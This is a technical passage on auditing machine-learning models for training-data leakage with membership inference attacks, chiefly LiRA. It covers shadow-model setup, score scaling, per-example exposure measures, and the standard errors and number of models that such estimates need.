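During training, software saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the developer may release the best one instead of the last. Jebreel and colleagues trained most of their models for up to 100 epochs and stopped early if 20 epochs passed without improvement. They kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, meaning accuracy on data held out for such decisions.

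In a subset experiment, using the half of the pool that a model did not train on as validation data biases the leakage measurement. Those pictures are the model's non-members, so choosing the checkpoint that does best on them raises the OUT scores and makes leakage look slightly smaller than it is. If chance makes the accuracy of ten late checkpoints vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, choosing the highest adds about 0.3 points on average. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest training loss has the opposite effect, because it selects the one that fits the members most closely.

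Choosing the checkpoint with a fixed validation set from outside the pool avoids both distortions, as does taking the last checkpoint after a set number of epochs. If the developer used one of these rules for the target, the tester should use the same one. The tester must also use the same checkpoint of a given model for every example. If the tester took each picture's scores from whichever epoch best separated its IN and OUT models, chance fluctuations would create a gap even for pictures whose inclusion in training had no effect on their scores.

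### Shadow models that do not match the target

An outside tester who guesses the training configuration wrongly makes the same mistake in every shadow model, so the IN and OUT models match each other but not the target. In a test that counts true and false positives among the target's actual members and non-members, this mismatch usually hides leakage rather than creating it, because all the scores come from the same target and the badly placed bell curves only make members harder to pick out.

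Carlini and colleagues measured the cost of wrong guesses on CIFAR-10, using 64 shadow models for each attack and comparing true-positive rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate. They varied one part of the configuration at a time:

- **Architecture.** They used three plain convolutional networks and three wide ResNets, a more elaborate design, in different sizes. The attack worked best when the shadow models had the target's architecture, but a similar network, such as a ResNet of half or twice the width, did almost as well.
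- **Optimizer.** They tried two versions of stochastic gradient descent, with and without momentum, and the Adam optimizer. The choice made little difference for either the target or the shadow models.
- **Augmentation.** They trained with no augmentation, with mirroring, with mirroring and shifts, and with both of these plus cutout, which blanks out part of the picture. A wrong guess here did the most damage.

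The experiment does not separate two possible causes of the augmentation result. The attacker's guess determined both how they trained the shadow models and which altered copies of each picture they showed to the target. A wrong guess could have weakened the attack in either way.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 models that someone else had trained and published. Their attack on a ResNet-34 had a true-positive rate of about 5% at a 0.1% false-positive rate when the shadow models were also ResNet-34s, and about 4% when they were the shallower ResNet-18 or the deeper ResNet-50.

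Architecture mattered far more when Pradhan and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks. When the shadow models used a different pretrained network from the target model, the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell by nearly 93%. They trained only a new last layer, so the frozen earlier layers determined how each network represented a picture. Which pictures are hard to classify probably depends on the pretrained network, whereas the ResNets in the other experiment all learned from CIFAR-10 itself. A tester who audits a fine-tuned model therefore needs to know which pretrained network it was built on.

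### Data that do not match the target's

Testers often draw the shadow models' subsets from a pool that includes the target's training data, which an outside attacker would rarely have. Carlini and colleagues checked whether this overlap inflates the results. They trained a target and 128 OUT models on 50,000 pictures each from CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with 210,000 ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object. The attack did equally well whether or not the shadow models' data could overlap with the target's.

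Carlini and colleagues then trained the target model on CIFAR-10 pictures and the shadow models on ImageNet pictures. This mismatch lowered the attack's true-positive rate at low false-positive rates, yet the AUC was much higher, which they could not explain. A tester who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that the mismatch improved the attack, even though the attack had become worse at confidently identifying members.

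A tester without the target model's training data can substitute other data from the same source, but data from a different source can hide leakage. For a hospital's model, the substitute would be scans from the same machines and a similar mix of patients, if the tester can get them.

### Half the pool and the deployed model

Leakage measured on models trained on half the pool is likely to be higher than that of a deployed model trained on all of it, because each example tends to affect the model more when the training set is smaller.

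Tobaben and colleagues measured how quickly leakage falls as the dataset grows. They trained a new last layer on a pretrained network and attacked it with LiRA, using 256 shadow models. For Patch Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of tissue in two classes, the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate was 3.2% with 256 training images per class, 0.7% with 4,096 and 0.2% with 65,536. Across six datasets, the results at that false-positive rate fitted this relation:

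log₁₀(TPR − FPR) = −0.627 log₁₀ S + 0.300 log₁₀ C − 0.173

S is the number of training examples per class and C is the number of classes. The relation accounts for 93% of the variation in the logarithm. Doubling S multiplies TPR − FPR by 2^−0.627, or about 0.65. If fine-tuned models trained on half the pool have a true-positive rate of 8.1% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the relation predicts a true-positive rate of 0.1% + 0.65 × 8.0%, or about 5.3%, for a model trained on the whole pool.

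Tobaben and colleagues explain the decline with a simple classifier that averages the training examples of each class and scores an example by its similarity to the average. One example makes up 1/S of its class average, so including it shifts its score by an amount proportional to 1/S. The random choice of the other examples gives the score a standard deviation proportional to 1/√S. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives a signal proportional to 1/√S, and in large classes TPR − FPR shrinks at the same rate. That corresponds to a coefficient of −0.5 for log₁₀ S, and the fitted coefficient was −0.506 at a 10% false-positive rate. At lower false-positive rates, the approximation needs larger classes to be accurate, which may be why the fitted decline was steeper.

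Adding data protects the most exposed examples less than the average example. Tobaben and colleagues computed a separate true-positive rate for every Patch Camelyon image, and the highest rate fell with dataset size with a coefficient of only −0.27. At that rate, doubling the dataset reduces the worst image's TPR − FPR by about 17%, compared with about 30% for the average at a 10% false-positive rate. Models trained on half the data are therefore a better guide to the worst case than to the average.

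They also estimated how much data would bring the true-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate down to the limit that differential privacy guarantees when ε is 1. With two classes, this would take about 160 examples per class for the average image and about 7 million for the most vulnerable one. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since their largest experiment had 65,536 images per class.

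The relation underestimates the true-positive rate for networks trained from scratch. For 2,500 pictures in each of 10 classes, it predicts about 1.1% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but Carlini and colleagues found 8.4% on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, with 250 pictures in each of 100 classes, it predicts 8.5%, and they found 27.6%. Tobaben and colleagues suggest that training every layer on the sensitive data may expose more. They also note that the attack on those networks was stronger because it queried altered copies of each picture. They caution that large networks trained from scratch may not follow a relation of this form, so a tester should not use it to correct half-pool results for them.

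A tester with extra data from the same population can avoid the correction by making the pool larger than the target's training set. Carlini and colleagues did this for the published CIFAR-10 models, which had trained on the standard 50,000 training pictures. They added the 10,000 test pictures to the pool and trained each of 256 shadow models on a random 50,000 of the 60,000. This made the shadow models' training sets the same size as the target's, but each picture had only about 43 OUT models, compared with 213 IN models.

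Without extra data, the tester has to choose whether to train on the smaller set for the same number of epochs or the same number of steps. At 256 pictures per batch, 100 epochs take 19,600 steps on 50,000 pictures and 9,800 on 25,000. Keeping the number of steps constant would show each picture to the model 200 times instead of 100, and the repetition could itself increase memorization. It is usually better to keep the number of epochs constant and compress the learning-rate schedule to fit.

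## Turning the models' outputs into a leakage estimate for each example

After training, the tester queries every model on every example in the pool and saves a score each time. With 200 models and 50,000 examples, this produces 10 million scores. Using a record of which examples each model trained on, the tester splits each example's 200 scores into an IN group, from models that trained on it, and an OUT group, from models that didn't. Every estimate of that example's leakage comes from comparing these groups.

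LiRA uses the comparison to guess whether a particular target model trained on the example. A tester can also use it without a target model, to estimate how exposed the example is whenever someone trains a model this way.

### Putting scores on a suitable scale

LiRA fits a bell curve to each group's scores, so the scores should roughly follow one. Confidence does not, because it cannot exceed 1 and the values for well-learned examples cluster just below 1. If an example's confidences average 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a quarter of the matching bell curve lies above 1. Loss has a similar problem because it cannot go below 0 and low losses cluster near 0. It also has a long tail of high values.

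Carlini and colleagues therefore convert the confidence p in the correct label with the logit function:

φ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Logit scaling turns confidences of 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 0, 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. The new scale has no upper or lower limit and spreads out the high confidences that were crowded near 1. On CIFAR-10, the logit-scaled scores roughly formed two bell curves, while the confidences and losses did not. The choice of score changed the attack's true-positive rate at low false-positive rates by orders of magnitude, although the AUC always stayed between 0.68 and 0.72.

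The formula needs care at very high confidences. Suppose a ten-class network's raw outputs, before it converts them to probabilities, are 20 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. Its confidence is about 0.00000002 below 1, and a computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1. Then 1 − p is 0, which has no logarithm. Carlini and colleagues avoid the subtraction by adding up the probabilities of the other classes:

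φ = ln(probability of the correct class) − ln(sum of the other classes' probabilities)

This gives a score of 17.8, but the tester needs the probabilities of all the classes. If the raw outputs are available, the tester can instead subtract the highest output among the other classes from the correct class's output, which gives 20 here. The attack works about as well with this score, and Carlini and colleagues recommend it where possible because it is simpler to compute.

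Some medical models check an image for several conditions at once, so there is no single correct label. Knolle and colleagues converted these models' raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1 across all the conditions, then set p to the total probability of the conditions the patient had. This worked better than fitting one joint bell curve to the separate conditions, probably because a joint curve takes more models to estimate accurately.

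### LiRA's guess about one target model

For each example, LiRA has five steps:

1. Compute the mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in of the example's IN scores.
2. Compute the mean μ_out and standard deviation σ_out of its OUT scores.
3. Query the target model on the example and convert its confidence to a logit-scaled score s.
4. Divide the height of the IN bell curve at s by the height of the OUT bell curve at s. The result is the likelihood ratio, Λ.
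5. Guess "member" if Λ is above a threshold. A higher threshold gives a lower false-positive rate.

Written out with a logarithm, the ratio is:

ln Λ = (s − μ_out)² / (2σ_out²) − (s − μ_in)² / (2σ_in²) + ln(σ_out / σ_in)

Suppose an example's IN scores average 5 and its OUT scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The formula then simplifies to ln Λ = 2(s − 4). A target score of 6 gives a ratio of about 55, meaning that score is about 55 times as likely from a model that trained on the example as from one that did not. A score of 4 gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, and a score of 3 gives 0.14. The probability of membership also depends on what share of the candidates are members. If only 1% are, a ratio of 55 raises the probability to about 36%.

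The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) justifies using this ratio. It states that no test with the same false-positive rate has a higher true-positive rate than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. If we divide the possible scores into narrow bands, flagging a band as "member" adds the fraction of OUT scores in that band to the false-positive rate and the fraction of IN scores to the true-positive rate. An attacker who must keep the false-positive rate under a limit therefore does best by first flagging the bands with the most IN scores per OUT score, which are the bands with the highest likelihood ratios.

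In principle, the lemma applies to the trained model as a whole, but nobody can calculate the probability of obtaining a given neural network. Carlini and colleagues therefore apply it to a single score. As a result, LiRA is guaranteed to be the best test only among those that use this score, and only if the fitted curves are correct.

Fitting curves is still worthwhile because the tester has too few scores to observe rare events directly. With 128 OUT scores, the tester can't observe the value that only one OUT model in 1,000 would exceed, but can estimate it from a fitted bell curve as 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. Carlini and colleagues used 400 times fewer models to match the results of an earlier attack that did not assume a curve.

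When the IN and OUT scores have the same spread, a higher target score is always stronger evidence of membership. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) explains that ln Λ contains a squared term when the spreads differ. A very high score can then count against membership. Suppose the IN scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the OUT scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A target score of 5 gives a ratio of 7.3, but a score of 8 gives about 0.00001. The score of 8 is six standard deviations above the IN average and only 3.3 above the OUT average, so LiRA treats it as strong evidence against membership. That conclusion is right if the scores follow the fitted bell curves exactly, but a real score of 8 may only show that the IN scores have a longer tail.

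Differences in spread also account for much of LiRA's advantage over a loss threshold. Dodd and colleagues analysed this in Gaussian-process regression, which is simple enough to work out exactly. Training on an example narrows the range of predictions for it, by an amount that varies between examples, and a loss threshold does not use this information. If the spreads were equal, LiRA could detect only the shift in the mean, but it would still have an advantage because it measures that shift from each example's own baseline.

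### Using OUT models only

An outside attacker may have to train the shadow models before learning which examples to test. Carlini and colleagues designed an offline version of LiRA for this case. It fits only the OUT curve and computes how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member:

offline score = Φ((s − μ_out) / σ_out)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With an OUT average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, a target score of 6 gives Φ(3), or 0.9987. Only about 0.13% of OUT models would score that high, so the attacker guesses "member". The version of the attack that uses both the IN and OUT curves is called online LiRA.

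Offline LiRA does not test whether a high score is typical of models trained on the example. Suppose two pictures have OUT scores that average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the target scores 5 on each. The offline score is 0.977 for both. If training on the picture raises the average to 6 for one and 3.2 for the other, with the same standard deviation, the online ratios are 4.5 and 1.5. The target's score is fairly good evidence of membership for the first picture and very weak evidence for the second.

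Two studies measured how much LiRA's true-positive rate falls when the attack is run offline, without the IN models. Carlini and colleagues found that, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the offline true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than the online rate with the same number of shadow models. Brännvall tested 12 combinations of dataset and architecture with 64 shadow models. At a 1% false-positive rate, the average true-positive rate was 21.6% offline and 26.6% online.

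Jebreel and colleagues found a much larger gap. On their standard CIFAR-10 models, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, online LiRA had a true-positive rate of 10.3% and offline LiRA had 3.3%. With stronger measures against overfitting, the rates were 2.7% online and 0.5% offline. When the models also started from a pretrained network, the online rate was 0.5% and the offline rate was 0.1%, which is no better than chance. A low true-positive rate from the offline attack is therefore weak evidence that a well-regularised model is safe.

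Brännvall modified the offline attack to roughly estimate the missing IN curve from other examples' IN scores. This raised the average true-positive rate from 21.6% to 24.6%, but lowered the rate for both CIFAR-10 architectures. A tester who trained on random halves doesn't need this estimate because every example already has its own IN models.

### What each part of LiRA contributes

Carlini and colleagues measured the contribution of each part by adding them one at a time. They began with attacks that correct each example's loss for its difficulty. The online version subtracts roughly the midpoint between the example's average IN and OUT losses, and the offline version subtracts the average OUT loss. These are the true-positive rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate:

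| Attack | CIFAR-10 online | CIFAR-10 offline | CIFAR-100 online | CIFAR-100 offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-example threshold on the loss | 1.7% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| With logit scaling added | 1.9% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| With bell curves added | 5.6% | 4.7% | 24.1% | 18.9% |
| With altered copies of each picture added | 8.4% | 7.1% | 27.6% | 22.3% |

Without a per-example threshold, logit scaling and altered copies together reached only 0.1%, which is chance.

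Logit scaling by itself barely helped the online attack on CIFAR-10 and made it much worse on CIFAR-100. On Texas, a dataset of hospital records, it lowered the true-positive rate from 14.9% to 8.4%, and adding bell curves then raised the rate to 33.2%. This is likely because subtracting a midpoint ignores how much an example's scores vary. A score 1 above the midpoint is strong evidence if the scores usually vary by 0.3 and weak evidence if they vary by 3. Bell curves account for this variation, but they often made the attack worse when Carlini and colleagues fitted them to unscaled losses, so a tester should use logit scaling and bell curves together or use neither.

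The altered copies are mirrored and shifted versions of the picture. Models trained with augmentation have often seen such versions of their training pictures, so each copy adds some evidence. LiRA fits a separate mean for each copy and a shared spread, then combines the copies as if their scores varied independently. One query per model gave a true-positive rate of 5.6% on CIFAR-10, and adding the mirror image raised it to 7.5%. With 18 copies it reached 8.4%, and using all 162 possible copies gave no further improvement. Knolle and colleagues used a simpler method and averaged each model's confidence over 16 copies.

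### How exposed is the example?

LiRA's classification of an example depends on the particular target model. Suppose the target trained on the example from earlier, with average scores of 5 and 3, but happens to give it a score of 3.2. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2, and LiRA wrongly classifies the example as a non-member. The low score is due to chance in training this model, so the example is at no less risk from the next model trained on it.

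To measure exposure under the training procedure, the tester compares the IN and OUT groups directly. The simplest measure is the difference in means, μ_in − μ_out, which estimates the average effect of training on the example. Carlini and colleagues also use a distance that takes spread into account:

distance = |μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out)

Knolle and colleagues compute an AUC for each individual example:

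AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

The AUC is the probability that a random IN model gives the example a higher score than a random OUT model does. When the IN and OUT scores are independent and each follow a bell curve, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ_in − μ_out and variance σ_in² + σ_out². The AUC is the share of the area under that curve to the right of 0.

For a single example, the true-positive rate is the share of IN models that an attacker correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of OUT models that the attacker wrongly flags. If the attacker flags every score above a threshold:

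TPR = Φ((μ_in − μ_out − zσ_out) / σ_in)

The value of z sets the false-positive rate. It is 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%.

For the example with means of 5 and 3 and standard deviations of 1, the difference in means is 2 and the distance is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. The AUC is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41), or 0.92. At a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is 3 + 2.33 = 5.33 and the true-positive rate is Φ(−0.33), or 37%. At 0.1%, the threshold rises to 6.09 and the true-positive rate falls to Φ(−1.09), or 14%.

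Training on this example raises a typical model's confidence from about 95.3% to 99.3%. Feldman and Zhang's memorization score would be only about 0.001, because nearly all the models label the example correctly whether or not they were trained on it.

### What the measures hide

The difference in means doesn't account for noise. If the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is 0.998, and an attacker would nearly always recognise the IN models. If both standard deviations are 4, the AUC is only 0.64, and the attacker would often be wrong.

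The distance corrects for noise, but it is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of the effect, and sampling error makes it positive even for an example that has no effect on training. With 100 IN and 100 OUT models, the distance for such an example averages about 0.06.

The distance is still useful for comparing groups of examples. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual pictures at a time to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and trained shadow models on the combined data. Distances were close to 0 for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, larger for ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object, larger still for CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels, and largest for CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels.

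The AUC hides what happens at low false-positive rates. The following invented examples all have means of 5 and 3 and the same AUC, but their spreads differ. An attacker flags every score above a threshold:

| Spread of the scores | σ_in | σ_out | Distance | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |
| Narrower without training | 1.32 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 74% | 63% |
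| Narrower with training | 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.6% | 0.001% |

In the last row, the OUT scores vary so much that a threshold high enough to exclude nearly all of them also excludes nearly all the IN scores. This may be common, since Dodd and colleagues found that training on an example narrows the spread of scores.

The likelihood ratio does better than a simple threshold in this case. Jälkö and colleagues give its exact true-positive rate for unequal spreads. When the IN scores have the narrower spread, the best test flags scores close to this value:

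m = (μ_out σ_in² − μ_in σ_out²) / (σ_in² − σ_out²)

For the last row, m is 5.33, and flagging scores in a narrow band around it gives a true-positive rate of 1.0% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, which is far better than 0.001% but still low. The IN curve is at most about ten times as high as the OUT curve, so the true-positive rate of any test based on this score is at most about ten times its false-positive rate.

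Like the difference in means, Knolle and colleagues' AUC misses leakage that changes only the spread of the scores. If the IN and OUT scores both average 3 but have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, Knolle and colleagues' formula gives an AUC of 0.5, while Jälkö and colleagues' formula for the AUC of the likelihood ratio gives 0.84.

The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate comes closest to measuring what a cautious attacker cares about, but it depends most heavily on the assumed curve. In the worked example, the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate is 6.09, and 100 OUT scores would usually include none that high. Jälkö and colleagues expect the AUC to be more stable, but note that it can miss leaks that occur with low probability. It is sensible to rank examples by AUC and report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate for those near the top, along with both means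 and standard deviations so that readers can calculate the other measures.

Jebreel and colleagues tested whether exposure rankings are more repeatable than LiRA's guesses. They repeated a CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different random seeds, training 256 models each time. At a 0.001% false-positive rate, LiRA flagged 4,833 pictures as members in at least one repetition, but only 367 in all 12.

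They then gave each picture an exposure score, the median of ln Λ among its IN models minus the median among its OUT models. For the worked example, this is 2 − (−2) = 4. When they took the top 2.24% of pictures from each repetition, 368 were in all 12 lists and 2,280 were in at least one. The stable group was therefore the same size, but fewer than half as many pictures appeared in only some of the lists. Across all pictures, the rankings from two repetitions had an average correlation of 0.835. The very top was less stable, and the top-500 lists from two repetitions shared an average of 330 pictures.

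### Checking that the bell curves fit

Brännvall used the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails, to check whether the scores follow a bell curve. Each example had about 128 IN scores and 128 OUT scores, and Brännvall tested the two groups separately. At the 5% level, about 5% of groups should fail even if every group follows a bell curve. For a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, about 6% of examples failed, so the fit was good. For a different ResNet on CIFAR-100, 74% of the IN groups failed, and plots showed that their tails were too heavy.

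LiRA and similar attacks still outperformed the alternatives when they had enough shadow models. Brännvall attributes this to the target's score usually falling near the middle of the distribution, where the bell curve is accurate. That explanation supports LiRA's typical guesses more than it supports a true-positive rate calculated at a 0.1% false-positive rate, which depends on the tail. On a normal curve, 0.1% of scores lie more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If the OUT scores instead follow Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, about 0.5% of them lie above that cutoff, so the actual false-positive rate is about five times the stated one.

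A tester can check the AUC without assuming any curve. With 100 IN scores and 100 OUT scores, there are 10,000 IN-OUT pairs, and the share in which the IN score is higher estimates the AUC. If this share differs clearly from the formula's result, the curves fit badly and the tester should report the share instead.

A single example has too few scores for a similar check on the tail, so the tester pools the scores from all examples. The tester first standardises each example's OUT scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. With 50,000 examples and 100 OUT models each, this gives 5 million standardised scores. About 1% should be above 2.33 and about 0.1% above 3.09. If 0.5% are above 3.09, the calculated true-positive rates at a 0.1% false-positive rate are not reliable. The fit can be good across the pool but poor for the most exposed examples, so the tester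 should repeat the count for those separately.

Plotting the scores of the most exposed examples is also useful, because a group's scores can have two peaks. Suppose a picture has a near-duplicate in the pool. Its OUT scores average 6 in models that trained on the duplicate and 2 in models that did not, while its IN scores average 6 either way, all with a standard deviation of 1. If half of the OUT models trained on the duplicate, a single bell curve fitted to the OUT scores has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.2. The formula then gives an AUC of 0.79, and counting pairs gives 0.75, but the AUC among models that did not train on the duplicate is 0.998. Dividing the OUT models by whether they trained on the duplicate would reveal this higher AUC, while replacing the bell curve with a more flexible one would not.

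## How many models to train

The number of models needed depends on what the tester wants to claim. An average over 50,000 examples can be accurate with a few dozen models, because the errors on individual examples largely cancel out. A claim about one example usually requires hundreds of models, because it depends on that example's scores alone. Estimating how often an attacker would succeed on that example at a very low false-positive rate can require thousands.

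### Averages over the whole pool

Suppose a tester attacks one target model using 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members. A false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 25 false positives, which is enough to set a threshold. A rate of 0.001% allows only 0.25, so the tester has to set the threshold above every non-member's score, and the result depends on the highest of those scores.

The result also depends on which target model the tester trains. Jebreel and colleagues measured this by using each of their 256 models in turn as the target and the other 255 as shadow models, which takes no extra training. On their standard CIFAR-10 models, LiRA's true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate averaged 10.3%, with a standard deviation between targets of 0.6 percentage points. With stronger measures against overfitting, the average was 2.7% and the standard deviation 0.7 percentage points, so a single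 target could easily give a figure a quarter too high or too low. At a 0.001% false-positive rate, the average was 0.25% and the standard deviation 0.20 percentage points.

Confidence intervals often leave out the variation that comes from training different models. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing library from Meta and demonstrates LiRA on CIFAR-10 with one target model and seven shadow models. The attack had an AUC of 0.607 and an accuracy of 57.4% (95% interval 57.0% to 57.8%). The interval was calculated by repeating the analysis on 1,000 random samples of the examples, so it measures how much the result depends on the choice of examples, but not how much it would change with another target or another seven shadow models.

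Jälkö and colleagues tested how few models are enough to estimate the average true-positive rate across examples well. For reference, they trained 4,096 models, calculated each example's true-positive rate separately at a 1% false-positive rate, and averaged the results. The usual shortcut, which pools the likelihood ratios of all examples and applies one threshold, overestimated this average because one threshold fixes only the average false-positive rate. A pooled false-positive rate of 1% could mean 2% for half the examples and 0% for the rest.

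They put every example on the same scale before pooling by standardising its scores with its OUT mean and standard deviation. They also reverse the sign if training lowers the example's score. Every example's OUT scores then follow roughly the same bell curve, so one threshold gives them all about the same false-positive rate. With this change, 64 models came close to the reference.

### The standard error of one example's AUC

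For a single example, the tester needs to know the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that an unlimited number of models would give. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, derived it for radiologists telling diseased patients from healthy ones. With IN scores in place of the diseased patients and OUT scores in place of the healthy ones, their formula is:

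SE = √{ [θ(1 − θ) + (n_in − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n_out − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (n_in × n_out) }

Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ)

Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

Here θ is the AUC, and n_in and n_out are the numbers of IN and OUT models. Q₁ is the probability that two random IN scores are both higher than a random OUT score, and Q₂ is the probability that one random IN score is higher than two random OUT scores. The formula includes them because different pairs can share a score. For example, 100 IN and 100 OUT models make 10,000 pairs, but one unusually high OUT score affects 100 of them.

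With 100 models on each side and an AUC of 0.5, Q₁ and Q₂ are both 1/3 and θ² is 1/4. The top of the fraction is 0.25 + 99 × 0.0833 + 99 × 0.0833 = 16.75. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.041. These are the standard errors for other cases, with half of the models on each side:

| Models | AUC 0.5 | AUC 0.8 | AUC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.132 | 0.102 | 0.053 |
| 64 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.029 |
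| 200 | 0.041 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so with 200 models, an AUC estimate of 0.5 has an interval from 0.42 to 0.58. Halving the standard error (SE) requires four times as many models. At an AUC of 0.5, the number of models required is about 1/(3 × SE²), so a standard error of 0.02 requires about 830 models and 0.01 requires about 3,300.

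The formula is best taken from the original paper. Knolle and colleagues, who trained 200 models per dataset, cite it for their standard errors, but their printed version appears to contain two mistakes. It has θ in place of the first θ², and it gives Q₁ as θ/(1 − θ). As printed, it gives a standard error of 0.42 at an AUC of 0.95, where the original gives 0.016. They report small standard errors for all records, so the mistakes probably affect only the printed formula, not their calculations.

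The simple expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume that the scores follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that normal distributions give almost the same standard errors, and that exponential distributions give slightly larger ones for AUCs of 0.8 or more. The formula also slightly overestimates the standard error of an AUC calculated from the means and standard deviations of fitted normal distributions. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, the standard error at an AUC of 0.95 with 200 models is about 0.013, while the formula gives 0.016.

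A symmetric interval fails when the AUC is near 1. With 20 models and an estimate of 0.95, it would run from 0.85 to 1.05, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil's rule of thumb is that the symmetric interval is unreliable if m(1 − θ) is below 5, where θ is the AUC and m = θ(1 − θ)/SE² is the number of independent pairs that would give the same precision. At an AUC of 0.95, m(1 − θ) is about 9 with 200 models, 3 with 64 and 1 with 20. One solution is to calculate the interval on the logit scale and convert it back, which gives about 0.68 to 0.99 for 20 models.

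Comparing two training configurations takes more models than measuring one. Suppose a change in training lowers one example's AUC from 0.90 to 0.825. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a developer needs 176 IN and 176 OUT models under each configuration, or 704 in total, according to Hanley and McNeil's sample-size table.

### Picking out the most exposed examples

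A ranking can be useful even if the individual estimates are imprecise, as long as the examples differ by more than the noise. Suppose a tester ranks the same pool twice, training 256 new models each time, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.8. If the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of models, the correlation would be about 0.5 with 64 models and 0.94 with 1,024. A tester could still use a ranking from 64 models to look for exposed groups of examples, but its exact order would be unreliable.

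Examples at the top of a ranking need particular care because they get there partly by luck. Suppose none of the 200,000 examples in a pool leaks anything, so every true AUC is 0.5. With 200 models, the standard error is 0.041. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, about 1,500 examples will have estimates above 0.60, about 25 will be above 0.65, and the highest will be near 0.68. The usual formula would give that highest example a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.75, which looks like clear evidence of a leak.

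The problem is much worse with fewer models. Ten IN and ten OUT scores can fall in 184,756 orders, if we only track which scores are IN and which are OUT. One of those orders puts every IN score above every OUT score. So among 200,000 examples that leak nothing, about one will have an AUC of 1.0 by chance.

Even in pools that contain real leaks, the highest estimates tend to be too high. The same overestimation occurs on a smaller scale when a tester describes a patient by the highest AUC among the patient's records, as Knolle and colleagues do. For a patient with ten records that leak nothing, the highest of ten independent estimates averages 0.56 with 200 models.

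One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of examples tested. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 200,000 examples at 5%, an example's estimated AUC has to be about five standard errors above 0.5, which is 0.71 with 200 models. An example with a true AUC of 0.68 would exceed that threshold only about a quarter of the time. With 400 models the threshold falls to 0.65, and the same example would exceed it about nine times in ten. A tester who can tolerate some false alarms can instead use a less strict rule, such as limiting them to an expected 5% of the flagged examples.

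Passing the threshold shows that an example leaks, but its estimated AUC will tend to be too high. To measure how much it leaks, the tester should train new models. For example, the tester could choose the top 100 examples with the first 200 models, train 200 more on new random halves, and recalculate those examples' AUCs from the new models alone, so that luck in the first batch cannot affect the new estimates. Because the second batch tests only 100 examples, its Bonferroni threshold is also lower, at about 0.63.

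If training more models is too expensive, the tester can shrink the estimates towards their average. Suppose the 200,000 estimates average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each has a standard error of 0.041. Noise accounts for 0.041² / 0.05², or 67%, of their variance, so only 33% reflects real differences between examples. The tester multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by 0.33, so an estimate of 0.70 becomes 0.57.

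Shrinkage works well for most of the pool, but it can hide the most exposed examples. It would reduce an estimate of 0.95 to 0.65, even though 0.95 is 11 standard errors above 0.5 and cannot plausibly be luck. This happens because simple shrinkage assumes that the true AUCs follow a bell curve, while in practice a few examples may be far more exposed than the rest. Training new models is a better way to measure those examples.

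### Rare false positives for one example

The number of OUT scores limits how low a false-positive rate the tester can measure by counting. With 100 OUT scores, the measured rate can change only in steps of 1%. If the tester sets the threshold above all 100 scores, the observed rate is 0%, but the true rate could be as high as 3%, since an event with a 3% chance has about a 5% chance of never occurring in 100 independent models. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 OUT models, none scoring above the threshold, which means training about 6,000 models on random halves of the data.

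*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Every picture therefore had about 10,000 OUT models, enough to estimate its false-positive rate by counting how many were above the threshold. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, that is about ten models. A count of ten leaves a random error of about a third in the false-positive rate, but that hardly matters for the most exposed picture, which had a true-positive rate of 99.9%, compared with about 4% for the dataset as a whole.

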